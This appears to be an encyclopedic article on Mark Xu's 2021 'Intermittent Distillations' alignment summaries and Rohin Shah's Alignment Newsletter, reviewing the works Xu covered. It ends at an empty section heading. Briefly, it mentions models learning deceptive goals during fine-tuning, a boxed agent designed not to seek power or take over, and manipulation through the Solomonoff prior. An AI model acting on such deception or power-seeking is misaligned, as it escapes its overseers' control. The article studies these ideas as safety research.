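# Mark Xu's "Intermittent Distillations": A 2021 Series of AI Alignment Summaries

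## The Alignment Newsletter and the start of Xu's series

"Intermittent Distillations" is a series of four posts in which the researcher Mark Xu summarized papers and essays relevant to AI safety and gave his opinion of each. The first issue came out on March 17, 2021, and the fourth in early July. Xu published them on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, and the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong. On the series page, *Intermittent Distllations* [sic], Xu (2021) called the series "an intermittent publication summarizing content relevant to AI safety." He opened the first issue by calling it "my low-budget version of Rohin's Alignment Newsletter," referring to the digest of alignment research that Rohin Shah had been sending out since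 2018.

In early 2021 Xu was doing research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit and one of the oldest organizations in the field, with Evan Hubinger as his mentor. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, Xu (2021) distinguished two senses in which people say a system has a goal. A system is goal-directed in the behavioral sense if assuming it has a goal helps an observer predict its behavior. To be goal-directed in the mechanistic sense, its internals must divide into a goal and a process that optimizes for that goal. A maze-solving program might search systematically or just use good heuristics, and an observer could have trouble telling which.

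The distinction matters for inner alignment, the problem of making a trained model pursue the objective it was trained on. Training selects for good behavior on the training data, so a model can learn a different goal that produces the same behavior on that data but different behavior in new situations.

### Research debt and distillation

The word "distillations" in Xu's title comes from *Research Debt*, an essay by Olah and Carter (2017) in the online journal Distill. They argued that the less effort an author puts into explaining an idea, the more effort each reader needs to understand it. They called this effort interpretive labor. Suppose that N researchers are all trying to follow each other's work. Each spends an amount of effort *a* on explaining their own ideas and an amount *b* on understanding each colleague's, so the total per person is roughly *a* + *bN*. Only the second term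 grows with the field. In a field of a hundred people, an extra hour spent on an explanation saves time overall if it saves each of the other 99 more than about 36 seconds.

Authors usually don't spend the extra hour, and the work they skip accumulates as research debt. Once a field is large enough, reading everyone else's work takes too much effort, so people specialize and the field fragments.

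Shah guessed in 2019 that most of AI safety's technical and policy researchers were a group of only 100 or 200 people. But the literature relevant to their work includes much of machine learning, and without a shared digest each of them would have to search it separately.

Olah and Carter called the remedy research distillation. They argued that a good explanation often has to transform the idea, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so a field can't hand the job to non-experts. The AI Alignment Forum used the word more loosely. Its *Distillation & Pedagogy* tag page, last updated in August 2020, defines distillation as the process of making a complex subject easier to understand, with a quotation from Olah's essay underneath. Xu's title fits this looser sense, since his entries compress a work into a few paragraphs and comment on it but don't usually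 rebuild the idea. The word's technical use in machine learning, for training one model on another's outputs, is unrelated.

### The Alignment Newsletter, 2018 to 2022

Shah was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley when the newsletter began. Someone at a CHAI seminar suggested that members take turns finding new papers for each other. Shah already kept notes on his reading and offered to do it all himself. After a little under two months of internal emails, he sent the first public issue on April 9, 2018. The newsletter had 889 subscribers a year later and 2,443 by April 2021, when Shah (2021) reviewed its progress in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*. *Alignment Newsletter*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, gives a figure of over 2,600 for May 2022.

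The Alignment Newsletter was roughly weekly, but in the summer of 2019 it slipped to every other week. In *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*, Shah (2019) reported a backlog of more than 100 articles and asked for people who would write at least 20 summaries each. The following month, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) listed eight active summarizers, all with the option of pay, and a new publisher, Georg Arndt, who took over production. With their help, the newsletter returned to a weekly schedule. By April 2021, though, more than half of the contributors had stopped writing, and Shah, by then at the AI lab DeepMind, was again writing most of the text. He didn't try to replace them, because the newsletter had changed.

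Shah described the change as one from "advertisements" to "explanations." An advertisement states a problem and a result so that readers can decide whether to open the paper, while an explanation also gives the key insight behind the result, so that many readers won't need to. Explanations are longer, so the newsletter carried fewer summaries, and Shah increasingly chose works by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment. He warned that the newsletter was no longer as good an overview of the field and that readers should not treat inclusion as a judgment of a work's quality. He said he was often wrong about how important a work was, even by his own standards, and that his opinion of a paper he felt lukewarm about almost always rose after he talked to its authors.

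A public spreadsheet contained every summary the newsletter had carried. Shah once suggested that people think of him as the maintainer of this spreadsheet, who incidentally emailed out a list of changes every week. He recommended that busy readers skip the emails, keep the spreadsheet open, and search it for any interesting paper they came across.

The newsletter stopped in the summer of 2022, about a year after Xu's last issue. Issue 172 appeared that July after a gap of several months, with an apology from Shah, who said he had been busy and a bit tired of writing it. He planned to continue but did not promise a weekly schedule. Issue 173 is the last in the series list (Shah, 2018, *Alignment Newsletter*), and its audio edition is dated July 21, 2022 (Shah, *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*).

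Shah never settled to his own satisfaction whether the newsletter was worth the work. In 2019 he estimated that each issue took 15 to 20 hours, most of them his. About 450 people opened each email at the time, so an issue made up for the hours spent on it if it saved each of them two or three minutes, which seems a low bar. But he got very few comments and did not know who most of the subscribers were.

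Shah's survey, which he ran with the 2021 retrospective, drew 66 responses, at least one of them a duplicate, from a list of 2,443. People working in the field were more likely to respond. On a scale from 1 ("Useless") to 5 ("This is amazing!"), respondents gave the newsletter as a whole 4.47. They gave regular summaries 4.27, the highlights 4.02, Shah's opinions 3.95 and the long single-topic issues 3.88. They most often said that the newsletter kept them up to date, especially on work that was not on the Alignment Forum. Two years earlier, Shah had called his opinions probably the key feature. Respondents rated the regular summaries about 0.3 higher, but the sample is too small and self-selected to conclude much from that gap.

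### Shah's rules and Xu's format

Some respondents asked how Shah chose what to include, and about a month later he described his editorial policy in issue 149. He looked for works that presented something conceptually new, with decent evidence that it was true, useful or worth considering. He would therefore usually skip a replication unless he had doubted the original result. For the highlights, he asked whether most technical alignment researchers would find the piece useful to read.

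Shah's rule was that an entry's summary should contain things the authors would agree with, while his opinion should contain things he believed, whether or not the authors did. He often sent both to the authors before publication, and they were usually content apart from specific quibbles.

In his summaries, Shah usually left out claims he thought were wrong unless they were central to the work, in which case he typically noted his disagreement in the opinion. This could make a paper look sounder than it was, even when every sentence of the summary was accurate, and readers had no way to see what was missing. Shah had also decided at the start to avoid strong criticism of individual papers in the newsletter and to argue elsewhere.

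Xu took over the division into summary and opinion and not much of the apparatus around it.

| | Alignment Newsletter, 2021 | Intermittent Distillations, issue 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Weekly, with gaps | None promised |
| Writers | Shah, with occasional contributors | Xu |
| Choice of works | Mostly recent, by a stated policy | Six works, the oldest from 2017, with no stated policy |
| Top of an entry | Title, authors and name of the summarizer | Title and author, a link to the work, and a link to the newsletter's summary if there was one |
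| Summary | What the authors would agree with | The main claims, with remarks on what Xu skipped |
| Opinion | Optional; two of the five research entries in issue 149 have one | In every entry |
| Review by the authors | Often | Xu mentions none |

The opinions in Xu's first issue are blunter than Shah's. He ends one by calling a paper's conclusion "pretty false to me," and in another he finds most of the mathematics uninteresting. He also admits that he has forgotten the source of a finding he cites about what babies look at, and that he has not covered all of one essay's arguments and objections.

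These admissions are useful because readers can see from them where they still need to read the original. But Xu sometimes includes his own opinions under the heading "Summary." There he writes of one paper that its mathematics is "not that important" and that he finds an appendix amusing. The paper's author is unlikely to agree with the first remark, and by Shah's rule both belong under "Opinion." Readers of Xu's summaries therefore have to watch for unlabeled judgments.

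This first issue received 25 points on LessWrong, where points are a tally of weighted votes. The four Alignment Newsletter issues before the April 2021 retrospective received between 13 and 36.

### What a second summary adds

Four of the six entries in issue 1 link to the newsletter's summary of the same work. Summarizing these works again looks like wasted effort, because Shah's versions were already public and searchable.

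When Shah asked for contributors in 2019, he wrote that he had developed "idiosyncratic beliefs" and had become worse at reading a post from its author's point of view. He hoped more writers would bring in a wider range of opinion. He was also slightly worried about information cascades. Nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so they might all adopt a belief because it had appeared there, then take each other's agreement as evidence. A second summarizer leaves out different details and raises different objections. Xu came from research on inner alignment, and he judged several of the works he summarized by whether they helped with it.

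Xu's reading seems not to have been entirely independent of Shah's. In a post on goal-directedness from the same months, Xu listed five properties that goal-directed systems have. He credited them to a literature review by the researcher Adam Shimi but quoted them from Shah's summary of it. Shimi replied in the comments that the review had two more authors, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman, and that the five properties were the ones on which the literature concentrates and agrees. The three of them had not claimed that all five were necessary or equally important. By the time the list reached Xu's post, a report on what other people had written had become a description of the systems themselves. A new summary of the review could have caught this only if it was made from the original rather than from Shah's summary.

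The other reason to write a second summary is that it helps the person writing it. At the top of the series page, Xu quoted Shah's advice that anyone "going to bother reading an article carefully" should "probably summarize it." Writing a summary forces a reader to decide what the main claim is and how the steps connect. Difficulty doing this can reveal a gap in understanding, because, as Olah and Carter observed, people who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it as well as they could. In *Honesty about reading*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reported something similar about nonfiction books. He spends at least as much time writing about a book and rereading it as he does on the first reading. If he only moved his eyes over the words, he wrote, he would probably remember little beyond the title.

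This private benefit changes over a career. Shah estimated that the newsletter took roughly 700 to 800 hours in its first year, and that he would have spent about half of those reading and summarizing papers anyway. At the start, the newsletter added four or five hours a week to what he would have done without it. A year later it added eight to ten, because he had less to gain from reading so widely. Xu, working under a mentor in early 2021, was closer to where Shah had been in 2018, and he had not promised to continue once the reading stopped being useful to him.

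## The first three issues, to May 2021

Xu published the second issue and a page for the series on April 14, 2021, and the third issue on May 15. These issues received 32 and 21 points on LessWrong, close to the first issue's 25. Xu's *Strong Evidence is Common*, a 289-word post published four days before the series began, received more than 250.

The first issue is about 3,200 words long and covers six works. Two are about learning: *A critique of pure learning* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, and *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), by Danny Hernandez and three colleagues. Two more are about how a machine might learn what people want even though people make mistakes: *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, and Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020). Ajeya Cotra's essay *The case for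 aligning narrowly superhuman models* was less than two weeks old when Xu summarized it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, presents a mathematical design for an agent with no reason to seek power.

### Innate wiring and the size of the genome

Zador argued that most animal behavior comes from wiring that the genome specifies before birth, and that this wiring also lets animals learn so quickly afterwards. Many researchers had instead concluded that animals must learn mostly from unlabeled data, because artificial neural networks need enormous numbers of labeled examples, which young animals don't get.

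Zador wrote the paper to oppose the view that human learning must rely almost entirely on unsupervised data. Xu's summary mentions innate behavior, but it begins by attributing that view to Zador, and Xu's opinion begins by agreeing with it.

Xu also puts the information in the human genome at "about 1.5Gb." The genome has about three billion bases of four kinds. Each base carries two bits, so the total is about six billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Zador rounded this to about 1 gigabyte. Xu may have counted both copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are nearly identical, so the second adds little information.

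The factor of two doesn't affect Zador's argument. A human brain has roughly 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and it takes about 37 bits to specify where one connection goes. Listing every connection would take several times 10^15 bits, hundreds of thousands of times what the genome can hold, so the genome has to contain compact rules for wiring a brain instead. Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and suggested that it helps animals generalize, because compact rules can't encode every incidental detail of an ancestor's environment.

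Xu doubted that the genome's size had been a real constraint, because he saw little sign that evolution had pushed for a larger one. He is probably right that evolution could have produced a larger genome, since the Australian lungfish's is about 14 times as long as ours. But Zador's argument only requires that the full wiring diagram doesn't fit in our genome, and it wouldn't fit in one as long as the lungfish's either.

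Xu's better point was that babies might also be born with habits that lead them to useful training data, such as a preference for looking at faces. He called such a habit an innate learning heuristic. He also thought that babies get more feedback than Zador allowed, for example from their parents' expressions. He disagreed that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain" can achieve general intelligence, calling this conclusion "pretty false". He gave no reason, though an obvious one is that different mechanisms can produce the same abilities.

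### How much data pre-training saves

Language models also build on earlier training when they learn a new task. Developers first train a model on a large body of general text (pre-training), then on a smaller set of examples of the task (fine-tuning). Hernandez and his colleagues measured how much pre-training reduces the task data a model needs.

They pre-trained models of various sizes on English text and fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python. For each one, they worked out how much Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. Xu explains the measure with an example. If a model needs 1 gigabyte of task data without pre-training and 0.1 gigabytes with it, then pre-training was worth 0.9 gigabytes. The authors called this the effective data transferred, *D_T*, and found that it follows a simple formula:

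*D_T* = *k* · *D_F*^α · *N*^β

Here *D_F* is the amount of fine-tuning data, *N* is the number of model parameters, and *k* is a constant. For English to Python, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

Xu reports that making a model ten times larger has roughly the same effect as using 100 times as much fine-tuning data, which follows from the exponents. Multiplying *N* by 10 multiplies *D_T* by 10^0.38, or about 2.4, and multiplying *D_F* by 100 multiplies *D_T* by 100^0.18, or about 2.3. These factors are nearly equal because β is about twice α.

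But *D_T* is only the data that pre-training saves. The model also learns from the fine-tuning data itself, so the total is *D_T* + *D_F*. Suppose that *D_F* starts at one unit:

| Data transferred at the start | Total with a model 10 times larger | Total with 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | about 2,400 | about 2,390 |
| 10 units | about 25 | about 123 |

The equivalence holds in the first row but fails badly in the second, where the extra data helps much more than the larger model. The first row is close to an example in the paper, where a 40-million-parameter model was fine-tuned on only 300,000 characters of Python. The paper's formula was fitted to cases like this, where task data is scarce. Xu mentions this low-data regime but doesn't say that the factor of 100 depends on it.

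The factor also depends on what the model saw in pre-training. A lower α means more overlap between the pre-training data and the task, though Xu's description of α as that overlap suggests the opposite. Replacing half of the English text with code in other programming languages lowered α to 0.096 and left β at 0.38. With those exponents, making the model ten times larger increases the amount of data transferred as much as using about 9,000 times more fine-tuning data.

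Xu expected that, if such laws held, using a larger pre-trained model would be "far more efficient per dollar" than collecting more task data. The formula doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether he was right. A larger model costs more to train and to use. But developers can spread the training cost by fine-tuning one pre-trained model for many tasks, as Xu expected them to.

Pre-training can also make a model worse. The paper reported this in small models with a lot of fine-tuning data and called it ossification, because the pre-trained weights had settled into a state that further training could not easily change. Xu offered an explanation based on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network already contains small subnetworks ("winning tickets") that would train well on their own. He suggested that pre-training collects good tickets and fine-tuning picks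 one. A small model may have no ticket that suits the task, and it then has to unlearn what it collected before it can build one. The experiments did not test this conjecture.

Training in two stages also worried him. A week before the third issue, Xu published a post titled *Pre-Training + Fine-Tuning Favors Deception*.

### Separating values from planning

Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people value from what they do. People don't always act in their own best interest, so the machine has to work out both what they want and how they go wrong in pursuing it. Earlier researchers had treated these mistakes as random noise, but human errors are often systematic.

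In this model, behavior has two parts. A reward function *R* describes what the person values, and a planner *p* turns those values into actions. Together they produce the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation. The machine can observe only π. Someone who loses a game of chess probably wanted to win and played badly, but the same moves also fit a player who wanted to make exactly those moves and succeeded perfectly.

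Many such pairs fit any behavior, which is a version of what theorists call a no-free-lunch result. The usual way to choose among hypotheses that fit the data equally well is to prefer the simplest, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't help, using three absurd explanations that fit any policy:

- The person values nothing, so *R* is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π whatever the reward is.
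- The person is perfectly rational, and *R* gives a point for every action that π would take and nothing for any other.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational and always picks the worst action, and *R* takes away a point for every action that π would take.

No explanation can be much shorter than π, because running the planner on the reward produces π. Each of these three is only slightly longer than π. To write the second one, for instance, a programmer takes the program for π, adds a line that turns it into a reward, and adds another that picks the highest-scoring action. The length of all three is therefore within a small constant of the shortest possible explanation in any reasonable programming language.

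The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe a person's actual values and biases, which vary between people and cultures. A preference for simplicity would then count against the true explanation.

Xu describes this argument accurately, and he found the informal version strong enough to accept the conclusion. He added that preferring programs that run quickly wouldn't help either. He is less careful in describing another theorem in the paper, about how badly a machine could do.

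That theorem concerns regret, the gap between how well a policy does and how well the best policy would do. Suppose that under some reward *R* the best possible score is 100, the worst is 0, and the machine's policy scores 30, so its regret is 70. If the person's real reward is the opposite, −*R*, the best score is 0 and the machine gets −30, so its regret is 30. The two regrets always add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. Both rewards fit the person's behavior, because that behavior could come from a planner that ignores the reward. So whatever the machine does, its regret could be at least half of the maximum.

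Xu writes that the policy is "half as bad" as the worst one, but it should be "at least half as bad." He concludes that a machine can't hedge against catastrophe without "a distribution over possible human policies." But the theorem assumes that the machine already knows the human policy. The machine lacks a distribution over the ways of dividing that policy into values and planning. Xu's wording suggests that watching people more closely would solve the problem, but the theorem shows that it wouldn't.

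In the only comment on the issue, a reader called the result "very weak" and thought it obvious that inferring values requires assuming that the planner is trying, in some sense, to achieve them. The reader had a definition of intelligence based on program length and thought it offered a clear path to a solution.

One such assumption would score a candidate reward higher when fewer random programs do as well on it as the person does, and lower when the reward is more complicated. This rules out all three absurd explanations. If the person values nothing or is anti-rational, every program does at least as well as the person, so both explanations score low. If the person is perfectly rational, very few programs do as well, but the reward is as complicated as the policy itself, so the penalty cancels the advantage.

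The comment is therefore right that a modest assumption rules out the examples in the proof. But Armstrong and Mindermann had said that some such assumption, which they called a normative assumption, was needed and that no amount of observation could supply it. It is also unclear whether this assumption would give the right answer for real people. Someone who procrastinates every day is very good at procrastinating, and a machine would need some further reason not to treat procrastinating as the person's goal. The commenter wasn't sure the approach was enough for alignment without full access to the human policy.

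Xu noted that people infer each other's values all the time, so they must have assumptions that work. He hoped that a machine could learn these assumptions through imitative generalization, a proposal in which an AI searches for explanations that fit the data and seem plausible to people. He was also interested in an appendix on narrowing down an agent's planner by looking at its source code, the mechanistic approach to goals that he had proposed in his own research. He considered the problem central to any plan for learning human values, and he was pessimistic about research that assumed it away.

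Demski's *Learning Normativity* starts with language, which people learn correctly from flawed examples. No one speaks perfectly, yet children can end up speaking better than the people who taught them. Demski called the rules they pick up "norms" and proposed that AI systems should learn norms for human values in a similar way.

Any feedback might be wrong, including feedback about how to interpret feedback. Demski tried to solve this with quantilizers, which choose at random from, say, the best 10 percent of options instead of always taking the best one. This limits the damage when the measure of "best" is slightly wrong. He applied the method to actions, to the process that learns which actions are good, to the process that learns how to learn, and so on, until another level would change nothing. Xu describes this as taking "90th percentile" options at each level, which is a little misleading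 because a quantilizer can pick any option in the top group.

Xu liked the discussion of norms but wasn't sure how they differed from quantilization or from values. He thought most human goals already look more like norms than like a quantity to maximize without limit. He doubted that a system needs to learn at every level, because people could probably check whether the top level was safe. He also thought the method would require too many resources to compete with ordinary training, though he didn't think Demski had intended it to compete.

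### Getting models to use what they know

Cotra's essay is the most practical of the six works. She proposed that researchers take models that could already outperform most people at some task, such as giving medical advice, and work on getting them to do so. Xu's example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, which may "know" how to give better medical advice than most people but only "wants" to predict the next word. There may be no prompt that brings out everything it knows.

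Xu liked the proposal because it gives researchers practice on real systems and quick feedback, both of which the field lacked. He thought that moving some machine learning research in this direction would probably be good for safety overall. But he worried that the work might increase excitement about AI and speed up the deployment of powerful systems before anyone knew how to align them. He also worried that methods of getting latent abilities out of GPT-3 would not scale to GPT-4.

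The second worry was too pessimistic about at least one method. Xu's example of work in Cotra's direction was a 2020 OpenAI project on summarization. People compared pairs of summaries, and one model learned to predict which summary they would prefer. OpenAI then trained another model to write summaries that the first model would score highly. OpenAI used the same basic method on GPT-4 in 2023.

Xu said in the same entry that he considered inner alignment "the core problem in AI safety," so he thought viewing safety as a race between helpful and dangerous abilities was useful only if inner alignment turned out not to be a large problem. If a model has the wrong goal, getting it to use all of its abilities could make things worse. He was most excited by the chance that Cotra's program offered of learning "what GPT-3 is thinking," a question he was also working on. His *Transparency Trichotomy*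 took up Hubinger's classification of ways to understand a model, which include inspecting it after training and rewarding it during training for being understandable.

### An agent that only cares about a box

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter took a different approach to safety with BoMAI ("boxed myopic AI"), an agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator who gives it rewards. It maximizes only the current episode's rewards, and the episode ends if the operator opens the door. Nothing it causes outside the room can affect those rewards, so it has no incentive to seek power there.

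The agent still has to learn this, and it might form a mistaken model of the world in which events outside the room affect its reward. The paper's solution is to make the agent prefer models that use less computer memory. If a model that includes the outside world needs more memory than one that covers only the room, as the paper assumes, then the agent provably settles on a safe model eventually. "Asymptotically" in the title means that the guarantee applies only after enough episodes. Xu leaves out this limit in his summary when he writes that the agent "will not try to take over the world."

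Xu doubted that anyone could build a truly isolated room, but he found the general idea promising and wondered whether the "box" could be something other than a physical room. A week before the first issue, he and Hubinger had published a post on myopic agents, which care only about the very near future. They called certain agents of this type a possible way to build safe general AI.

He was much less interested in the proofs. As he put it, the authors assume that bad models take more space, penalize space, and conclude that the agent won't end up with bad models. He thought nearly all the insight was in the intuitions behind the mathematics.

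This describes the main theorem fairly and directs readers to the assumption about memory, where the design is most likely to fail. But the same preference for intuitions may explain his mistake about Armstrong and Mindermann's regret theorem. The exact statement of that theorem determines what a machine would need to know, and his loose paraphrase got this wrong.

Xu's favorite detail of BoMAI was that it acts on the single most probable model of the world instead of averaging over all of them. He had worried about the Solomonoff prior, a theoretical scheme that considers every possible program as an explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of those programs might contain intelligent beings who try to manipulate the predictions, and averaging gives every program some influence. An agent that uses only the most probable model ignores the rest, though Xu pointed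 out that this doesn't help if the most probable model is itself bad.

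## The fourth issue, July 2021, on chips, growth and technological progress

Xu published the fourth and last issue on July 8, 2021. All six works in it are about how technology and the economy grow and what might hold them back, whereas the first issue covered loosely related topics. It received 81 points and 9 comments on LessWrong, compared with 21 points and 1 comment for the third issue. A moderator also curated it, or selected it for wider attention, which probably accounts for part of the higher score. The moderator called the series "an excellent format" that let them sample more ideas and sources than they could have read alone, and valued having Xu's opinion of each.

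*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), by Saif Khan, Alexander Mann and Dahlia Peterson, maps how computer chips are made. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers what happens when an AI uses its intelligence to improve itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models automation across a whole economy. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, measures how much research it takes to keep progress going. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), by Béla Nagy and three colleagues, is about how costs fall as production grows, as is Carl Shulman's *Experience curves, large populations, and the long run*.

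### Control of the chip supply chain

Khan, Mann and Peterson reported that making a single chip takes more than 1,000 steps and more than 70 border crossings. The US industry contributed 39 percent of the supply chain's value, and the Taiwanese company TSMC had 54 percent of the market for manufacturing logic chips to other firms' designs. Only the Netherlands made extreme ultraviolet scanners, the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and only the United States had the full range of chip design software. China produced about two-thirds of the world's silicon, but the United States and its allies had reserves.

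Xu admitted he hadn't read the detailed country-level analysis carefully. He found the complexity of the chain "relatively awe-inspiring" and thought each monopolist had a lot of bargaining power. The role of design software was new to him. He noted that a country could get software illegally, but that a scanner with 100,000 parts is very hard to steal.

### Cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow growth take up more of it. Economists call this cost disease. Aghion and colleagues combined it with automation in a model where machines do some of the economy's tasks and people do the rest. In the model, extra output from one task is a poor substitute for output from another.

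Suppose that machines do half of the tasks and produce *A* units in each, while people produce *H* units in each of the others. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, a measure of how easily one output can replace another, the model gives total output as:

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*A* + 0.5/*H*)

If *A* and *H* are both 1, *Y* is also 1. Raising *A* to 10 raises *Y* to about 1.8, and raising it to 100 gives 1.98. Even unlimited output from the machines only shrinks the first term to zero, so *Y* can't go above 2 while *H* stays at 1.

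Automating more tasks raises this ceiling, because people can then concentrate on the tasks that remain. If machines take over 90 percent of the tasks and the same workforce moves to the other 10 percent, *H* rises from 1 to 5 and the ceiling rises from 2 to 50. At 99 percent, the ceiling is 5,000.

Aghion and colleagues used this effect to produce steady growth. They assumed machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so people's share shrinks toward zero. In their simulation, workers still end up with around two-thirds of all income, because their few tasks are essential and machines make everything else cheap.

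Xu explains the basic mechanism correctly, but he writes that "this general process produces overall balanced growth," meaning growth at a steady rate with stable income shares. In the paper, this is a special case that requires automation to be the only kind of technological change and fails if automation is too fast relative to investment. If machines also keep getting better at tasks they already do, the growth rate, capital's share of income, or both will generally rise.

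He was right to stress the elasticity of substitution. Aghion and colleagues argued that if the elasticity is exactly one, output can become infinite in finite time when machines do only half of the tasks, provided that new ideas raise output enough. Jones has since marked the last step of the published proof as wrong in an annotated copy, and he credits Phil Trammell with a correct one.

Xu liked the point that even one good that can't be automated might prevent explosive growth, but he was "pretty skeptical" that any such good exists. He had a vague sense, without data, that people who call something impossible to automate have mostly been wrong. He thought regulation was a more likely obstacle. For example, an AI might do all of a doctor's work while the law still required a human doctor to give the treatment. This could keep growth steady for a while before it became explosive.

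A reader suggested that "consumption by a human" might be such a good. An artist may want people to see a work, and an altruist wants people to have good experiences, so machines couldn't replace the human audience. Xu agreed that this was a reasonable example. He expected such limits to matter eventually unless the population grew enormously, but he wanted to know whether they would matter early enough to prevent rapid growth driven by AI. The ceilings above support this focus on timing, because a bottleneck in 1 percent of tasks limits growth only after a very large expansion.

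His skepticism doesn't answer the whole argument, because Aghion and colleagues also described bottlenecks that remain after machines can do every task. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can become. An essential process that can't improve much holds back growth whether a person or a machine runs it.

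*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies cost disease to AI research. If AI speeds up some research tasks but people still have to do others, the human tasks take up a growing share of the cost and eventually determine how fast the research goes.

### How much harder research gets

Aghion and colleagues argue that even fully automated research might slow down if the remaining discoveries are harder to make. AI might overcome the limits of human researchers, but it would not change what is left to discover.

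Bloom and colleagues tried to measure how quickly new ideas are becoming harder to find. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, then compared this number with the rate of progress. Xu describes the method well, along with its best-known result. The density of transistors on chips grew by a steady 35 percent a year for decades, but by the end of that period, sustaining this growth took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

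They summarized the difficulty of further progress in a number called β. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the equation behind it. If *A* is now the level of technology and *R* is research effort, then in the simplest version:

growth rate of *A* = *R* · *A*^(−β)

For the growth rate to stay constant, *R* has to rise in proportion to *A*^β, so research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^β each time technology doubles.

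Jones gives a β of about 3 for the US economy, so each doubling of productivity, *A*, requires three doublings of research effort, or 8 times as much. Xu mistakenly writes that it requires "3x." He also describes it as a doubling of the economy, but productivity is only one source of growth.

Xu gets the chip figure right. For chips, β is about 0.2, and he writes that each doubling of chip density requires "0.2 of a doubling" of research, or about 15 percent more. Density doubled roughly every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times. Increasing research effort by 15 percent 21 times multiplies it by about 19, close to the measured 18. As Xu says, chip research became so much less productive because chip density doubled so many times.

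The factor of 8 is approximate. In their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues tried two other ways of adjusting research spending for wages and got a β of 2.5 or 2.6 for the economy. Each doubling would then take about 6 times as much research, still twice Xu's figure. The chip estimate stayed at 0.2. Research productivity also fell in nearly every other case, although it rose on one of the two measures for cotton.

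Xu thought researchers had probably found the easiest ideas first. He had seen duplicated work suggested as another cause but doubted it happened often enough. The economy-wide data can't easily separate these explanations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows for duplication by assuming that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by only 2^0.75, or about 1.7. It also uses a lower β of 2.4. Research effort then has to rise about ninefold per doubling, so a different explanation leads to almost the same requirement.

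One commenter objected that if research spending rises and growth doesn't, spending may have little effect on growth, perhaps because the extra money is wasted or because good ideas come at random and official researchers only collect them. The commenter still considered falling productivity more likely. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) made a similar point about the economy-wide estimate, which assumes that more researchers produce faster growth. The raw US data don't support this assumption by themselves. A later Asterisk article, *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

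Another commenter blamed rules and industry standards. One standard for materials used in corrosive oil wells let committee members, some of whom represented established manufacturers, impose long and expensive tests on new alloys. The commenter said academic research on these alloys fell as a result. Delays like this would make research look less productive even if ideas were as easy to find as before.

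For AI, the main question is whether improvements can lead to further improvements. Xu reports Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution that they might. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 10 million years ago, or roughly 400,000 generations. A mutation with a tiny benefit spreads too slowly to become universal in that time, so additions to the brain must have kept bringing substantial benefits. This is evidence against rapidly diminishing returns, but the benefits are measured in surviving offspring, and a slightly cleverer person might outcompete rivals without being much better at science.

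Xu also took from Yudkowsky that self-improvement can level off or continue without limit, depending on the hardware available. If each gain in software leads to another gain half as large, the total approaches a limit, but if later gains are at least as large as earlier ones, the total grows without limit. More efficient software could also make AI more profitable and so increase spending on computers, just as using coal more efficiently can increase demand for it. Xu already knew most of this but found it clearly presented. He wished he had read it instead of the "AI-FOOM" debate, an earlier exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would advance.

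*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies the equation used for the economy to this feedback, assuming that AI does all AI research and that better software provides proportionally more research labor. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), where λ measures how much progress speeds up when research labor increases. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. With the economy's β of 3 and a λ of 1, each doubling of *A* would cut the growth rate to a quarter. But the paper cites estimates for AI software of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which would make each doubling take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be more than ten times faster after about 17 months.

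This forecast depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the research workforce more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas duplicated work would make it less than double. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, growth would be almost exactly steady. The forecast also assumes that AI can do all of the research, so it wouldn't hold if people still had to do some essential tasks.

### Production and falling costs

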